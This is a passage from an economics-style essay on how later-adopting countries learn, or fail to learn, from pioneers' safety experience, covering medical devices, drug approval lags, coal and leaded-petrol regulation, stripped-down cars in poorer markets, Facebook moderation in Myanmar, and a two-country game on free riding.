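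Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new heart, bone and nerve devices that received a CE mark between 2005 and 2010, and searched for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016. Of the 232 devices approved first in the EU, 62 (27%) had an alert or recall, compared with 11 (14%) of the 77 approved first in the United States. After adjusting for device type, company size and other differences, the hazard ratio was 2.9, meaning that at any given time after approval, a device approved first in the EU was almost three times as likely to have its first alert or recall. The 95% confidence interval is wide (1.4 to 6.2), mostly because so few of the devices approved first in the United States had an alert or recall.

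The group of 232 includes 103 devices that the United States had not approved at all, although Hwang and colleagues added a separate variable for those. They had no count of how many patients received each device, and a widely used implant has more chances to fail and more doctors to notice its failures. A recall can also mean that the manufacturer was alert. Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim (2012) concluded in an earlier review, *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, that recalls are a poor measure of how well a regulatory system works. One study they covered estimated that the EU had about 105 high-risk recalls between 2005 and 2009, similar to the American number, though the EU had approved more devices.

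The hazard ratio resembles Olson's result on the place of first launch, and selection could explain both. Manufacturers may have taken their least tested devices to Europe because the notified bodies would accept them. The ratio is little evidence of whether American patients gained from waiting, because testing that would require comparing the same device in both places.

Some indirect evidence suggests that they did. One set of 42 applications to the FDA included five devices that the FDA rejected an average of 4.7 years after Europe had approved them. But the usual reasons for rejection were flawed trials, missing data and results that were not statistically significant. As with thalidomide, the delay came from a demand for proof and had little to do with reports of injuries abroad.

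American approval came a median of 36.3 months after European approval for devices that needed full American trials, compared with one month for devices that only had to show equivalence, according to TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*. *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014) found gaps of three to seven years for new heart devices. American regulators ought to have learned a good deal from three years of European use.

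During the years when Europe was the pioneer in medical devices, its experience was the evidence that later countries found hardest to get. In one British study, only 2% of the manufacturers of recalled devices supplied their pre-market data when researchers asked. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* (Damkjær, Elkjær and colleagues, 2025) found 139 studies of device regulation and use, of which 97 covered only the American system and 16 only the European one. It quotes a notified body that refused a request because it saw "the clinical data as being commercially sensitive". The EU has since promised a public database, but it was still not fully working in June 2024.

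European doctors, meanwhile, tended to wait for trial results before using a new device. Hwang told TCTMD about research by Matthew Grennan and colleagues, who found that European sales of a device stay low until the results of its main trial appear. The manufacturer often ran that trial for the FDA. In those cases, Europe approved the device first, but most patients there received it only after the manufacturer had produced the evidence the FDA required. For these devices, the gap between approval dates overstates how much the United States could have learned from European use.

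It is uncertain how much a stricter first approval would help. A *JAMA* study of high-risk devices, as reported by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), found that neither the evidence before approval nor the regulatory route consistently predicted serious recalls. Some harms appear only once a product is in use, whichever regulator approved it.

### What the wait cost

The drug lag harmed patients whose lives a new drug could have saved. Among drugs introduced between 1977 and 1987, Americans waited 2.9 years longer than the British for cancer drugs and 3.2 years longer for heart drugs. AIDS activists drew attention to the harm and pressed the FDA to speed up AIDS drugs. Other patient groups and the industry then demanded faster reviews of other drugs, and in 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Firms began to pay fees, which the FDA used to hire more reviewers,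 and the FDA accepted review deadlines in return. The average review time fell from 24.2 months in 1992 to 14.2 months in 2002.

Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster reviews under the Act brought large gains to consumers. Olson argues that they overstate the gains by ignoring insurance. Economists infer what a drug is worth to patients from what people buy at a given price, but an insured patient pays only part of that price and may take a drug they value at much less than its full cost. Her own results also point to a drawback that critics of the drug lag tend to leave out. American patients who get a drug sooner get it after less use in other countries.

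Whether a delay saves more lives than it loses depends on the drug, by a rough calculation. Grabowski and Wang's average drug drew 12 reports of death a year. If a year's wait cut these by a third, as it did for serious reports in general, it would prevent about four a year, or a dozen over the three calendar years they followed each drug. If doctors report only one death in ten, the wait would save around 120 lives. On the lowest estimate, painkiller ulcers killed about 8,000 Americans while the FDA reviewed the ulcer drug misoprostol. If the drug could have prevented one in a hundred of those deaths, the delay led to 80 deaths, and if it could have prevented one in ten, 800. Delaying a hay fever drug would cause almost no deaths to weigh against the 120 prevented.

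The critics have a stronger case about the review itself. After accounting for foreign launches and the type of drug, Grabowski and Wang found no relation between the length of the FDA's review and later reports of harm. An earlier study by Olson had found that faster reviews were associated with more serious reactions, so the question was open for a while. A slow review might achieve less than a foreign launch because waiting reveals rare side effects only if people somewhere else are taking the drug. If every country waited the same length of time, they would all approve the drug knowing equally little about its rarer harms.

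Japan has since decided that its waits are too long. Researchers there now study late and missing drugs as a disadvantage to patients, and the Japanese regulator has launched a website to encourage firms to bring their products to the country (RAPS, 2025).

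## Do latecomers regulate sooner than pioneers did?

The FDA could keep a foreign drug off the American market until its maker had proved it safe. Governments required no such proof for coal-fired power plants or leaded petrol, which were in wide use long before anyone limited their pollution. Latecomers could still learn from the countries that cleaned up first, both that the pollution was harmful and how to remove it cheaply.

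### Coal-fired power plants

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide (SO₂) and nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm the lungs and cause acid rain. A scrubber can remove most of the SO₂ from the exhaust, but it is expensive and earns the plant's owner nothing, so few owners install one until the law requires it. Lovely and Popp (2008), in *Trade, Technology, and the Environment*, traced when 45 countries that use coal power first limited each pollutant, and could analyse 39 of them.

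Six of the 39 countries limited SO₂ before 1980. Five had incomes of roughly $15,000 to $20,000 per head at the time, in 1995 dollars, and the sixth, the Philippines, had American aid for environmental protection. From 1980 to 2000, countries adopted limits at lower and lower incomes. Lovely and Popp describe this as poor countries regulating "sooner", meaning at an earlier stage of economic development, though they regulated at later dates.

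The income at which countries regulated fell partly because, once the rich countries had regulated, only poorer ones were left. A popular theory, the environmental Kuznets curve, holds that pollution rises with income until a country is rich enough to care about it, and then falls. But if countries had all waited to reach the pioneers' income before regulating, the poorer ones would not have regulated by 2000.

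Lovely and Popp explain the pattern with a model in which a government weighs public welfare against money from a coal lobby. Leaving aside the rule's effect on electricity use and on prices, the government regulates when

αφ > P

Here φ is the damage done by one unit of pollution, P is the price of removing that unit, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight the government gives to public welfare. Learning that pollution is harmful raises officials' estimate of φ, and learning how to remove it cheaply lowers P. Either can lead a country to regulate, so we can't tell from the date of a law which one did.

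In the model, only P can change through learning. Lovely and Popp treat φ as fixed for each country, based on factors such as population density, and assume that everyone knows it. P falls as engineers in the pioneering countries improve the equipment. The study therefore credits cheaper technology partly because its model excludes learning about harm.

To measure the technology, they counted American patents on pollution-control equipment whose inventors had also sought protection in another country, a sign that an invention was valuable. They gave less weight to old patents, because inventions become outdated, and to very new ones, because inventions take time to spread. The resulting stock of knowledge about controlling SO₂, set at 100 in 1980, reached 240 by 2000.

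The stock is the same for every country in a given year, so its effect is hard to separate from that of other worldwide changes, such as growing concern about acid rain. Lovely and Popp therefore looked at whether openness to trade mattered more as the stock grew. Nearly all the scrubbers in their main database came from firms based in the United States, Japan, Germany or Switzerland, and a country that imports freely can get them more easily. At the 1980 level of technology, each extra percentage point of openness raised a country's chance of regulating SO₂ by 13% to 17%.

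Openness also discouraged regulation. A factory that competes with foreign firms can't pass higher electricity costs on to its customers, so its owners fight the rule harder. This effect was the stronger of the two until 1990 or 1993, depending on how Lovely and Popp measured openness. Even with the technology of 2000, their coefficients imply that an extra point of openness raised the chance of regulating by only 3% to 5% on balance.

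Only 24 countries in the sample adopted SO₂ limits between 1980 and 2000, which is few for an equation whose main version has 14 explanatory variables. Open countries may also hear more about foreign research and sign more treaties, so part of the access effect could come from learning about harm.

The NOx results give some support to the cost explanation. For the first, weak NOx limits, which plants could meet by adjusting their boilers, the access effect was about a third as large as for SO₂, as expected if access to technology matters less when the remedy is already cheap. But the effect disappeared for strict limits that required costly equipment. Most of the countries that adopted these limits were rich enough to make the equipment themselves, and several others were Eastern European countries that had to meet EU standards to join. In the journal version, Lovely and Popp (2011) dropped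 the question of why poor countries had regulated sooner from the title and, in the abstract, credited technology with earlier regulation in "non-innovating countries".

### Leaded petrol

The record for leaded petrol is longer and shows more directly what officials knew. In the early 1920s, General Motors needed an additive to stop its new engines from knocking, and its chemist Thomas Midgley chose tetraethyl lead. Wilson and Horrocks (2008), in *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*, date the first sales to 1923.

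Warnings about leaded petrol came almost at once. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (Needleman and Gee) recounts that the US Public Health Service asked about the danger to the public in 1922. Midgley answered that the company had considered it seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". In the autumn of 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey died of lead poisoning within about a week, and New York State banned the fuel. The next year Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed.

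The companies won the argument over leaded gasoline. General Motors paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test the exhaust on animals, and the firm that made the lead additive reviewed the drafts before publication. For decades afterwards, industry produced almost all the research on the subject. Other countries that looked to the United States for evidence would have found mostly reassuring results. Merrell similarly offered the FDA years of European thalidomide sales as proof of safety.

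Our World in Data's *How the world eliminated lead from gasoline* dates the first clinical evidence to 1969, but the study it cites is about acute poisoning with the additive itself, which had already killed workers in 1924. Most evidence about the much lower doses that children absorb from traffic came in the 1970s, when Herbert Needleman, co-author of the history above, measured lead in the teeth of Philadelphia schoolchildren. The delay before detection, D, was therefore 46 years if detection is dated to 1969 and about 50 if it is dated to the 1970s.

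Few countries had a between-country lag that long. Fink and colleagues estimate that even a country that got cars later than 90% of the others had them by about 1951, 28 years after leaded petrol first went on sale. If that country's petrol contained lead from the start, W was minus 18 years or worse, even before counting the time it took for the news to arrive and for anyone to act on it. If the warnings of 1925 had counted as detection, D would have been two years, and the same country would have had up to 26 years to choose a different fuel.

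### Thirty-five years between the first ban and the last

Our World in Data lists Japan as the first country to ban leaded petrol completely, in 1986, and Algeria as the last, in 2021. Japan's date is doubtful, because National Geographic puts the ban in 1980, and Wilson and Horrocks report that less than 3% of the petrol sold in Japan was leaded by 1981. Our World in Data's *Global phase-out of leaded petrol in road vehicles* (2021) draws its dates from a mixture of sources, including Wikipedia, and lacks dates for some countries. If Japan's ban came in 1980, the gap between the first and last bans could be 41 years rather than 35.

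None of those years was a safety learning window. Almost all petrol contained lead by the 1970s, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's press release *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), so the gap between bans measures how much longer the last country took than the first to ban a product both already had. For a country that adopted leaded petrol in 1951 and banned it in 2021, W was minus 70 years.

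Some latecomers did have another kind of window, because they banned leaded fuel while cars were still scarce, as they were in much of the world in 1990. The fuel had arrived decades before, but the usage lag meant that the ban spared children the leaded exhaust of all the cars that came later.

### Knowing about the harm was not enough

New Zealand was slow to remove lead from its petrol even though officials had been warned. In 1974 its petrol had the highest lead content in the world, 0.84 grams per litre, and the government's own Clean Air Council called for a reduction. The phase-out began in 1986, 14 years after the first American rules, and ended in 1996. Since officials had been warned by 1974 at the latest, R, the time needed to act, was at least 22 years.

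Wilson and Horrocks found that New Zealand officials kept asking for more proof. The Ministry of Energy, supported by the additive's supplier, Associated Octel, wanted a national survey of lead in people's blood before deciding. When an opposition politician proposed a bill against leaded petrol in 1982, government members answered that the country had unusually pure air. They were discounting foreign evidence because their country was different, which can be a sound reason but was a poor one in the case of children who lived beside busy roads.

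In the early 1980s, the government and the country's only refinery also chose equipment that left the refinery less able to make unleaded petrol. In the model's terms, α was low and P had risen, so a better estimate of φ changed little.

In 1970 General Motors announced that it would fit new cars with catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust but are ruined by lead. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then required petrol stations to offer a lead-free pump, mainly to protect the converters, so the United States did not start with children's health either. Limits on the lead in ordinary petrol followed, for health reasons.

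### Why later phase-outs were often faster

In *Later Abatement, Faster Abatement* (2001), the economist Hank Hilton found that countries that began removing lead later took less time to finish, partly because they made one very large cut instead of the series of small cuts the pioneers had made. Hilton took this as evidence that latecomers had learned from the pioneers.

However, phase-outs completed by 2001 give a biased measure of speed, because a country that began in 1995 is included only if it finished within six years, while one that began in 1972 could have taken 29. Later phase-outs offer a fairer test. The table includes some of them and, for African countries, counts from 2002, when UNEP began its campaign against leaded petrol.

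| Country or region | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1972 | 1996 | 24 |
| Japan | 1972 | 1980 or 1986 | 8 or 14 |
| New Zealand | 1986 | 1996 | 10 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2002 | 2006 | 4 |
| Algeria | 2002 | 2021 | 19 |

Nearly every country in sub-Saharan Africa still used leaded petrol in 2002, and none did four years later. This strongly supports Hilton's pattern of late starters phasing out lead faster. But Japan, a pioneer, may have been faster than New Zealand, and Iraq, Yemen and Algeria were among the last to finish, so starting late did not guarantee a fast phase-out.

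Cheaper refining partly explains why latecomers regulated leaded petrol sooner than pioneers did. Refiners had used lead because it was an inexpensive way to raise octane, the fuel's resistance to knocking, and by the 1990s they could buy proven substitutes. *Phasing Out Lead From Gasoline in Central and Eastern Europe* (Lovei 1997), a World Bank study, estimates the cost of removing lead at about two US cents a litre in Slovakia, including investment, and one to two cents in Romania. Romanian refineries could have made a large first cut in lead without losing any profit. Low cost was not enough on its own, however, because Romania still allowed 0.6 grams of lead per litre, and unleaded petrol had less than 10% of its market.

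Newer cars are a weaker explanation. Countries that import cars with catalytic converters have to supply unleaded petrol, and hardened engine valves don't need lead as a lubricant. But Lovei warned that cars in Central and Eastern Europe were old and replaced slowly, so waiting for new ones would take too long. Slovakia still finished phasing out leaded petrol by 1995.

Many countries held back because they believed their old cars would break down without lead. *The Phase-Out of Leaded Gasoline in the EU* (Löfgren and Hammar, 1999) reports that expected maintenance costs for cars without catalytic converters hardly differed between leaded and unleaded gasoline. A campaigner quoted by IATP, an American policy institute, told Africans that damage appeared only in extreme laboratory tests. An EPA guide for foreign officials says many governments had already decided to remove lead but were stuck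 because they didn't know how best to do it. Pioneers could settle doubts about old cars, since their own had kept running.

Outside help also mattered. UNEP counts 117 countries that still used leaded petrol in 2002, and its partnership supported 86 of them with technical advice, publicity and investment in refineries. The advice and publicity helped countries learn from others, but the refinery investment went beyond learning, so the African phase-outs don't show how fast governments would have moved without that money. UNEP's campaign also doesn't explain the earlier phase-outs. Lovei lists El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras and Nicaragua among the countries that had removed lead by the end of 1996, the year the United States finished, although other donors may have helped them.

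Knowledge of harm still played a part in some late phase-outs. Ghana's environment minister said the country's determination came partly from tests that found high levels of lead in people's blood. New Zealand's officials had demanded local measurements of this kind, but Ghana's campaigners used them to speed up a decision.

Lead paint is a useful comparison with leaded petrol because the same poison harms children in the same way. France, Belgium and Austria restricted it from 1909. The United States did not ban it indoors until 1971, although American doctors had reported a child's death from it in 1914. A survey of ten countries in Asia, Africa, South America and Eastern Europe, published in 2010, found paint on sale with up to nearly 40,000 parts per million of lead, when the American limit was 90. By then the evidence against lead in petrol had been public for more than thirty years,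 and it applied equally to paint. If knowledge of harm had driven the petrol bans, countries should have banned lead paint at about the same time.

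## When do products reach later markets without their safety features?

Paint makers knew how to make paint without lead long before stores in poorer countries stopped selling leaded paint. The same problem is easier to study in cars, because one company often sells a well-protected car in one country and a poorly protected one in another, and testers can crash the two into each other.

### Two cars from one manufacturer

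In June 2022, Global NCAP, a British charity's programme that supports crash testing around the world, crashed the cheapest sedan Hyundai sold in the United States, the Accent, into the cheapest it sold in Mexico, the Grand i10. The Accent had six airbags and electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. The Grand i10 had two airbags. The Accent protected its driver well, while the Grand i10's body became unstable and its driver would probably have had life-threatening injuries. Hyundai built the Accent for the American market in Mexico, and the Grand i10 in India.

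The comparison is imperfect because the two cars are different models, and a heavier car has an advantage in a head-on crash. Global NCAP's announcement doesn't give their weights.

Nissan offers a cleaner example of de-contenting. In *Safety gains aren't global* (2013), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, compared the Micra, which Nissan sold in Europe, with the March, which it sold in Brazil. The two cars looked identical to buyers, but the Micra had antilock brakes, stability control, and front, side and curtain airbags, while the basic March had no antilock brakes or stability control. The Micra earned four stars from the European testing programme, and the March earned two from the Latin American one, Latin NCAP. The programmes award stars differently, but in the same frontal crash test the March's body performed worse and protected the driver's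 legs poorly.

Other gaps come from old designs. *Latest Car to Car Crash test demonstrates 'zero star' double standard* describes a Global NCAP test that crashed a Peugeot Partner Patagónica, bought new in Argentina, into a Peugeot Rifter, bought new in Chile. Peugeot had developed the Patagónica in the late 1990s and was still making it with two airbags. The Patagónica's driver would have had life-threatening injuries, while the Rifter's driver was well protected. In Africa, Global NCAP crashed a new Nissan pickup, the 2019 Hardbody, into a second-hand Navara that Nissan had built in Europe in 2015, and presented the result as another double standard. A buyer in such a market may be safer in a used import than in a new car.

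Campaigners chose these pairs to make a point, so the crashes show that the gap exists but not how common it is. IIHS reports Global NCAP's estimate that about 20 million of the 60 million new cars sold in 2011 fell short of the UN standard for frontal crashes. Not all of those were stripped versions of better cars. Two of the worst performers in Latin America came from the Chinese firms JAC and Geely, which may simply have built weak cars.

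### Why leave out equipment that works?

When Nissan sold the March in Brazil without airbags, it already knew that airbags save lives, and it made a counterpart with them for another market. The learning window had been open for years, but Brazilian buyers gained nothing from it.

A firm fits safety equipment when buyers will pay more for it than it costs, or when the law requires it. Suppose stability control adds $100 to the price of a car, and a buyer who understands it would pay $400. If only one buyer in ten understands it, the other nine see only a car that costs $100 more than its rival. The firm then sells more cars by leaving the equipment out, even though it is worth $400 to every driver.

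Many American carmakers also resisted airbags until the late 1980s, when they began to advertise safety, according to IIHS. The change was due in large part to the government's crash ratings, which started in 1978 and let buyers compare cars. UChicago Medicine's *Study shows how low-cost auto safety features would reduce traffic deaths* describes the result as a feedback loop, in which buyers look for high ratings and firms improve their cars to keep them. Brazilians had no such ratings until Latin NCAP began testing in 2010.

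Carmakers usually reply that their cars are legal where they sell them, and that extra equipment would make a new car too expensive for people who now ride motorcycles. Global NCAP accepts that both Peugeots met local rules. The price argument has some merit, because even a two-star car probably protects a family better than a motorcycle does. But it would be stronger if carmakers sold the equipment as an option, and Nissan did not do so for side airbags or stability control on the March.

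The legal argument depends partly on who shaped the law. David Ward, who heads the charity behind Global NCAP, blames "relentless lobbying" by Mexico's car industry association for delays in adopting UN standards, first on crash tests and stability control and later on pedestrian protection. Ward is a campaigner, but if he is right, the industry helped to write the rules it now cites in its defence.

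### How many deaths would equal standards prevent?

In 2016 the British transport laboratory TRL calculated that Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Mexico could save 40,000 lives by 2030 if they applied UN vehicle standards, according to Automotive Fleet's *UN Vehicle Regulations Could Cut Latin America Road Deaths* (2016). *The potential for vehicle safety standards to prevent deaths and injuries* (Wallbank, Kent and colleagues, 2019) updated that work for TRL, and World Highways' *Latin America road safety plan proposed* (2019) puts the new total at just over 25,000 lives. Part of the drop may reflect the shorter time left before 2030.

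Kavi Bhalla and Kevin Gleason estimated in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2020 that better vehicle design could prevent about 33,000 deaths a year in Latin America, or 28% of the total, according to the Inter-American Development Bank. TRL's figure, by comparison, works out to little more than 2,000 a year.

TRL's four countries contain more than half the region's people, so the number of countries can't explain the difference. Timing probably explains most of it. Bhalla and Gleason asked what would happen if proven technologies were in wide use, whereas a law on new cars takes effect only as people replace their old ones. IIHS reports that a safety feature typically takes three decades to spread through the American fleet. The 33,000 is therefore closer to the yearly toll of the gap, and TRL's figure is closer to what a new law could achieve in its first decade.

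Both depend on how people drive. In an earlier paper on Latin America, also titled *The potential for vehicle safety standards to prevent deaths and injuries*, TRL warned that the savings it estimated would not happen unless many more people wore seat belts.

Crash tests understate the value of stability control because they can't measure its benefit in preventing crashes. The Pan American Health Organization's *Safer vehicles* cites Bhalla and Gleason's estimate that wider use of stability control and antilock brakes would cut deaths by 19.4% in the countries they studied. This equipment also protects pedestrians and motorcyclists, whom a driver's airbag doesn't protect.

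### Where the gap has closed

India has changed the most. In November 2020 Global NCAP gave zero stars to the S-Presso, a small car from Maruti Suzuki. Four years later the company volunteered its new Dzire for testing. The Dzire had six airbags, stability control and pedestrian protection as standard, and it became the first Maruti Suzuki to earn five stars from Global NCAP.

Two Indian rivals, Tata and Mahindra, had earned five-star ratings earlier, by January 2020, when Global NCAP still listed India among seven large economies that didn't require stability control. Publicity therefore seems to have led some firms to improve safety before the law required it. But India was also introducing its own crash-test rules in those years, so the ratings can't explain all of the improvement.

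Argentina and Brazil legally required front airbags in every new car from 2014. A legal minimum improves the worst cars but gives firms no reason to go further. The Partner Patagónica, for example, had only the two front airbags that Argentine law required.

Progress in the rest of Latin America has varied, even within one company. In December 2024 Latin NCAP gave Renault's Kardian four stars and its Sandero none. The Sandero had earned one star a decade earlier, but Latin NCAP has since made its tests harder, so an unchanged design can lose stars.

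### Did late motorisers make their roads safer earlier?

Countries that adopted coal power late limited its pollution at lower incomes than the early adopters had. If countries that adopted motor vehicles late had learned as well from other countries' experience, their road death rates should also have started falling at lower incomes.

Road deaths per person rise as a country gets richer and people buy vehicles, then peak and fall. Kopits and Cropper (2003), in *Traffic Fatalities and Economic Growth*, looked for the peak in data from 88 countries between 1963 and 1999. In simplified form, their equation is

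ln(F/P) = a + G(ln Y) + H(t)

F/P is road deaths per person and Y is income per head in 1985 international prices, which adjust for the cost of living. Each country has its own starting level, a, so a country that always records only half its road deaths does not distort the result. G is the curve relating road deaths to income, and H is a trend over time.

With a separate time trend for each region, road deaths peaked at an income of about $8,600 per head. With one trend for the whole world, they peaked at about $6,100. Britain, Belgium and Austria reached $8,600 in the early 1970s and South Korea in 1994. These figures are not enough to conclude that road deaths peaked at the same income in early and late motorising countries, or that South Korea gained nothing from two decades of foreign experience.

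The study can't support that conclusion, because it fits a single income curve to every country, which gives early and late motorisers the same turning point. In her doctoral thesis, also called *Traffic Fatalities and Economic Growth*, Kopits (2004) checked whether the curve had the same slope in highly developed countries and in the rest. She found no significant difference at incomes between about $1,400 and $8,600, but the death rate only starts to fall at the top of that range. Few of the less developed countries had been any richer.

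A simpler version of the curve peaked between $5,400 and $6,500 for highly developed countries and at about $10,000 for the others, though the second figure is mostly a projection beyond the incomes those countries had reached. This is weak evidence against learning.

The time trends are a better test because they show whether deaths in a country at a given income rose or fell over the years. The table converts Kopits and Cropper's estimates into yearly percentage changes at constant income.

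| Region | Deaths per person | Vehicles per person | Deaths per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | +2.3% | +7.8% | −5.2% |
| Latin America | +1.2% | +2.4% | −1.3% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | +1.1% | +3.1% | −2.8% |
| Highly developed countries | −1.5% | +3.0% | −4.6% |

The columns cover slightly different sets of countries, so they don't combine exactly. Chile, Costa Rica and other highly developed countries are in the last row instead of with their regions.

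At the same income, India and the countries of Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa had more road deaths per person, on average, in 1995 than in 1965. This rate trended downward in the highly developed countries, and also in the less developed countries of two regions that the table leaves out, Eastern Europe with Central Asia and the Middle East with North Africa. When Kopits uses more cautious standard errors in her thesis, the increases for India and sub-Saharan Africa remain statistically significant, but the increase for Latin America does not. Better counting of deaths may also account for some of the increase.

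Deaths per vehicle fell in every row, so later adopters may have learned from earlier ones, or at least imported better vehicles. Some of the fall comes from people moving from walking to cars, since a person in a car is less likely to die in a crash than a person on foot. But later adopters owned far more vehicles than earlier ones had at the same income, perhaps because motorcycles and used cars had become cheaper. In India, the extra vehicles more than offset the fall in deaths per vehicle.

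In rich countries, too, car equipment accounted for only a small part of the fall in road deaths. Kopits and Cropper (2008), in *Why Have Traffic Fatalities Declined in Industrialised Countries?*, examined 32 high-income countries and concluded that death rates fell mainly because pedestrians became safer. Between 1970 and 1999, deaths of pedestrians and cyclists fell by more than 60% on average, and deaths of vehicle occupants fell by 21%. Occupant deaths per kilometre fell mostly because alcohol abuse declined, medical care improved and there were fewer young drivers.

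In a summary for Resources, a magazine of the American institute Resources for the Future, the researchers attributed nearly 30% of the decline in occupant deaths to the shrinking share of drivers under 24. Latecomers can copy drink-driving laws but not this demographic change, so those with many young people need other ways to reduce deaths. Kopits nevertheless suggests in her thesis that vehicle standards and seat-belt enforcement may do more for developing countries than spending on roads, so the missing equipment still matters.

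### Facebook in Myanmar

An online service's safety features include the people who check what its users post. *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook commissioned from the non-profit consultancy BSR, reports that fewer than 1% of people in Myanmar had a smartphone or internet at home in 2009, and that by 2018 about 20 million, more than a third of the population, used Facebook. Shops sold phones with Facebook already installed and sometimes opened the customer's account, and for most users Facebook was the internet.

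Facebook banned hate speech worldwide under one set of rules, but enforcing them in Myanmar took reviewers who could read Burmese. In August 2018 it had 60, or one for every 330,000 users there. The company was building a worldwide review team of 20,000 for more than two billion users, about one for every 100,000. By November it had 99 reviewers for Myanmar, according to Warofka (2018), in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, written for the company. That was still one for every 200,000 users.

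The shortage mattered because someone had to find the posts. Of the hate speech Facebook removed in Myanmar in the last quarter of 2017, it had found only 13% before users reported it. The army had begun its attacks on the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, that August. By the last quarter of 2018, the share was 63%. Neither figure measures how much hate speech stayed up, since Facebook counted only what it removed.

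Most people in Myanmar wrote in Zawgyi, a way of encoding Burmese letters that differs from the international standard, which made it harder for Facebook's software to detect abuse. Users also tended to copy and paste posts instead of sharing them, so removing one copy left the others in place. Local organisations ended up reporting much of the abuse, and one person told BSR that it felt as if Facebook "has outsourced the job to us".

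A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that senior army officers should be investigated for genocide. It called Facebook a useful instrument for spreading hate and the company's response "slow and ineffective", though improving. In March, the mission's chair had spoken of the "determining role" of social media, Time reported. The mission was more careful in its final report and asked for an independent study of how far posts had led to violence. Hatred of the Rohingya was also much older than Facebook, so the missing reviewers alone can't explain the killings.

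Warofka accepted BSR's conclusion that Facebook had not done enough before 2018. BSR also stressed that much was outside the company's control, and one interviewee said that "the context is the problem". *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, called BSR's review "anodyne" and argued that the press had mistaken it for an admission of guilt. BSR kept editorial control, but Facebook paid for the review, so the UN mission is the better source on the company's failings.

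The mission found that Myanmar's authorities had condoned hate speech and repeated its themes. The commander-in-chief used Facebook himself until the company banned him in August 2018. Prosecutors charged at least 61 people over online speech in the year to May 2017. If a law had given this government more power over Facebook, it might have used that power to silence the people who needed protection. That makes Myanmar a harder case than Mexico, where the government only had to adopt a UN standard.

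### The conditions these cases share

In each case the company could sell the product without the protection. A car runs without side airbags, and Facebook loads on a phone even if nobody at the company can read the posts. Safety was a separate expense, as it was on Boeing's 737 MAX, where one cockpit alert worked only for airlines that had bought an optional display. BSR's interviewees recognized that doing better would be expensive, and one wondered whether Facebook could provide this kind of moderation in more than 150 countries.

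Buyers and users could not see which protections were missing. The March looked like the Micra, and users in Myanmar saw the same Facebook and the same written rules as everyone else. No local authority made the companies supply the missing protections, because the law lagged behind in Mexico and the authorities in Myanmar were part of the danger.

Outside testers can detect a missing safeguard more easily in some products than in others. Latin NCAP can buy a car anonymously and crash it, and anyone who speaks Burmese can test whether an AI model gives harmful answers in that language. But nobody outside Facebook could measure how much hate speech its reviewers were missing, and Facebook could not give the UN mission figures for Myanmar.

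## When does learning from others become free riding?

Incident evidence becomes what economists call a public good when somebody publishes it, because one government's use leaves no less for the others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. If Facebook had measured and published how much hate speech its reviewers in Myanmar were missing, officials anywhere could have used the figures. Leslie Florence's letter about thalidomide and nerve damage helped Frances Kelsey in Washington as much as it helped doctors in Britain, and the FDA paid nothing for the observations behind it.

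Collecting evidence costs much more than reading it, because someone has to use the product, notice the injuries and trace them to their cause. A country that does this work gets only part of the benefit, so it has a reason to do less than would be best for all countries together, and to let others start. Unpublished evidence isn't a public good, because a company can keep it to itself, as nearly all the manufacturers did when British researchers asked for data on recalled medical devices.

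### A game for two countries

Suppose two countries can each adopt a new technology now or in a year's time, and only the next ten years matter. There is a 30% chance that the technology is harmful in both countries, and otherwise it is safe in both. If it is safe, each country gains 10 for every year it uses it. If it is harmful, a country loses 30 in its first year of use, after which both countries know about the harm and neither uses it again.

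A country that adopts at once can expect 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 30 = 61. If the other country waits a year, it adopts only if the technology proves safe, in which case it gets nine years of benefit, so it can expect 0.7 × 90 = 63. If both wait a year, neither learns anything, and each faces the same risk with one less year of benefit, which is worth 0.7 × 90 − 0.3 × 30 = 54.

| Payoffs (A, B) | B adopts now | B waits a year |
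|---|---|---|
| A adopts now | 61, 61 | 61, 63 |
| A waits a year | 63, 61 | 54, 54 |

Each country prefers the other to go first, because by waiting it avoids an expected loss of 9 and gives up an expected benefit of only 7. But each would rather go first than have both wait. Its best choice therefore depends on what the other will do. If each believes the other is about to adopt, both wait, and both end up with 54.

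How often this happens depends on how well the governments can predict each other. Suppose neither knows the other's plans. If a country thinks the other will adopt with probability 7/9, waiting is worth 7/9 × 63 + 2/9 × 54 = 61, the same as adopting. If both adopt with that probability, both wait about 5% of the time. With ten countries instead of two, the chance that all of them wait rises to about 19%, because each is less likely to adopt when more others might.

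The two countries' combined payoff is highest, at 124, when exactly one of them waits. It is 122 if both adopt at once and 108 if both wait. The country that waits free rides on the other's risk, but this does no damage, because a second adoption in the first year would only have exposed more people to a danger that one country was already testing.

If a harmful technology cost 250 in its first year instead of 30, going first would be worth 70 − 75 = −5, so neither country would do it. But if one did, the other's expected gain would be 63, and the two together would be 58 better off. For any cost between about 233 and 443, neither country would go first even though the two together would gain if one did. At a cost of 250, the country that waits could pay the pioneer 34, which would leave each of them with 29. Without such a payment, neither country adopts the technology or finds out whether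 it is safe.

The game also assumes that the harm appears within a year. If it took two years, a country that waited for the evidence would get only 0.7 × 80 = 56, so both countries would adopt immediately. A slow harm removes the incentive to free ride, but only because the loss from waiting for evidence exceeds the benefit.

### Experimenting in company

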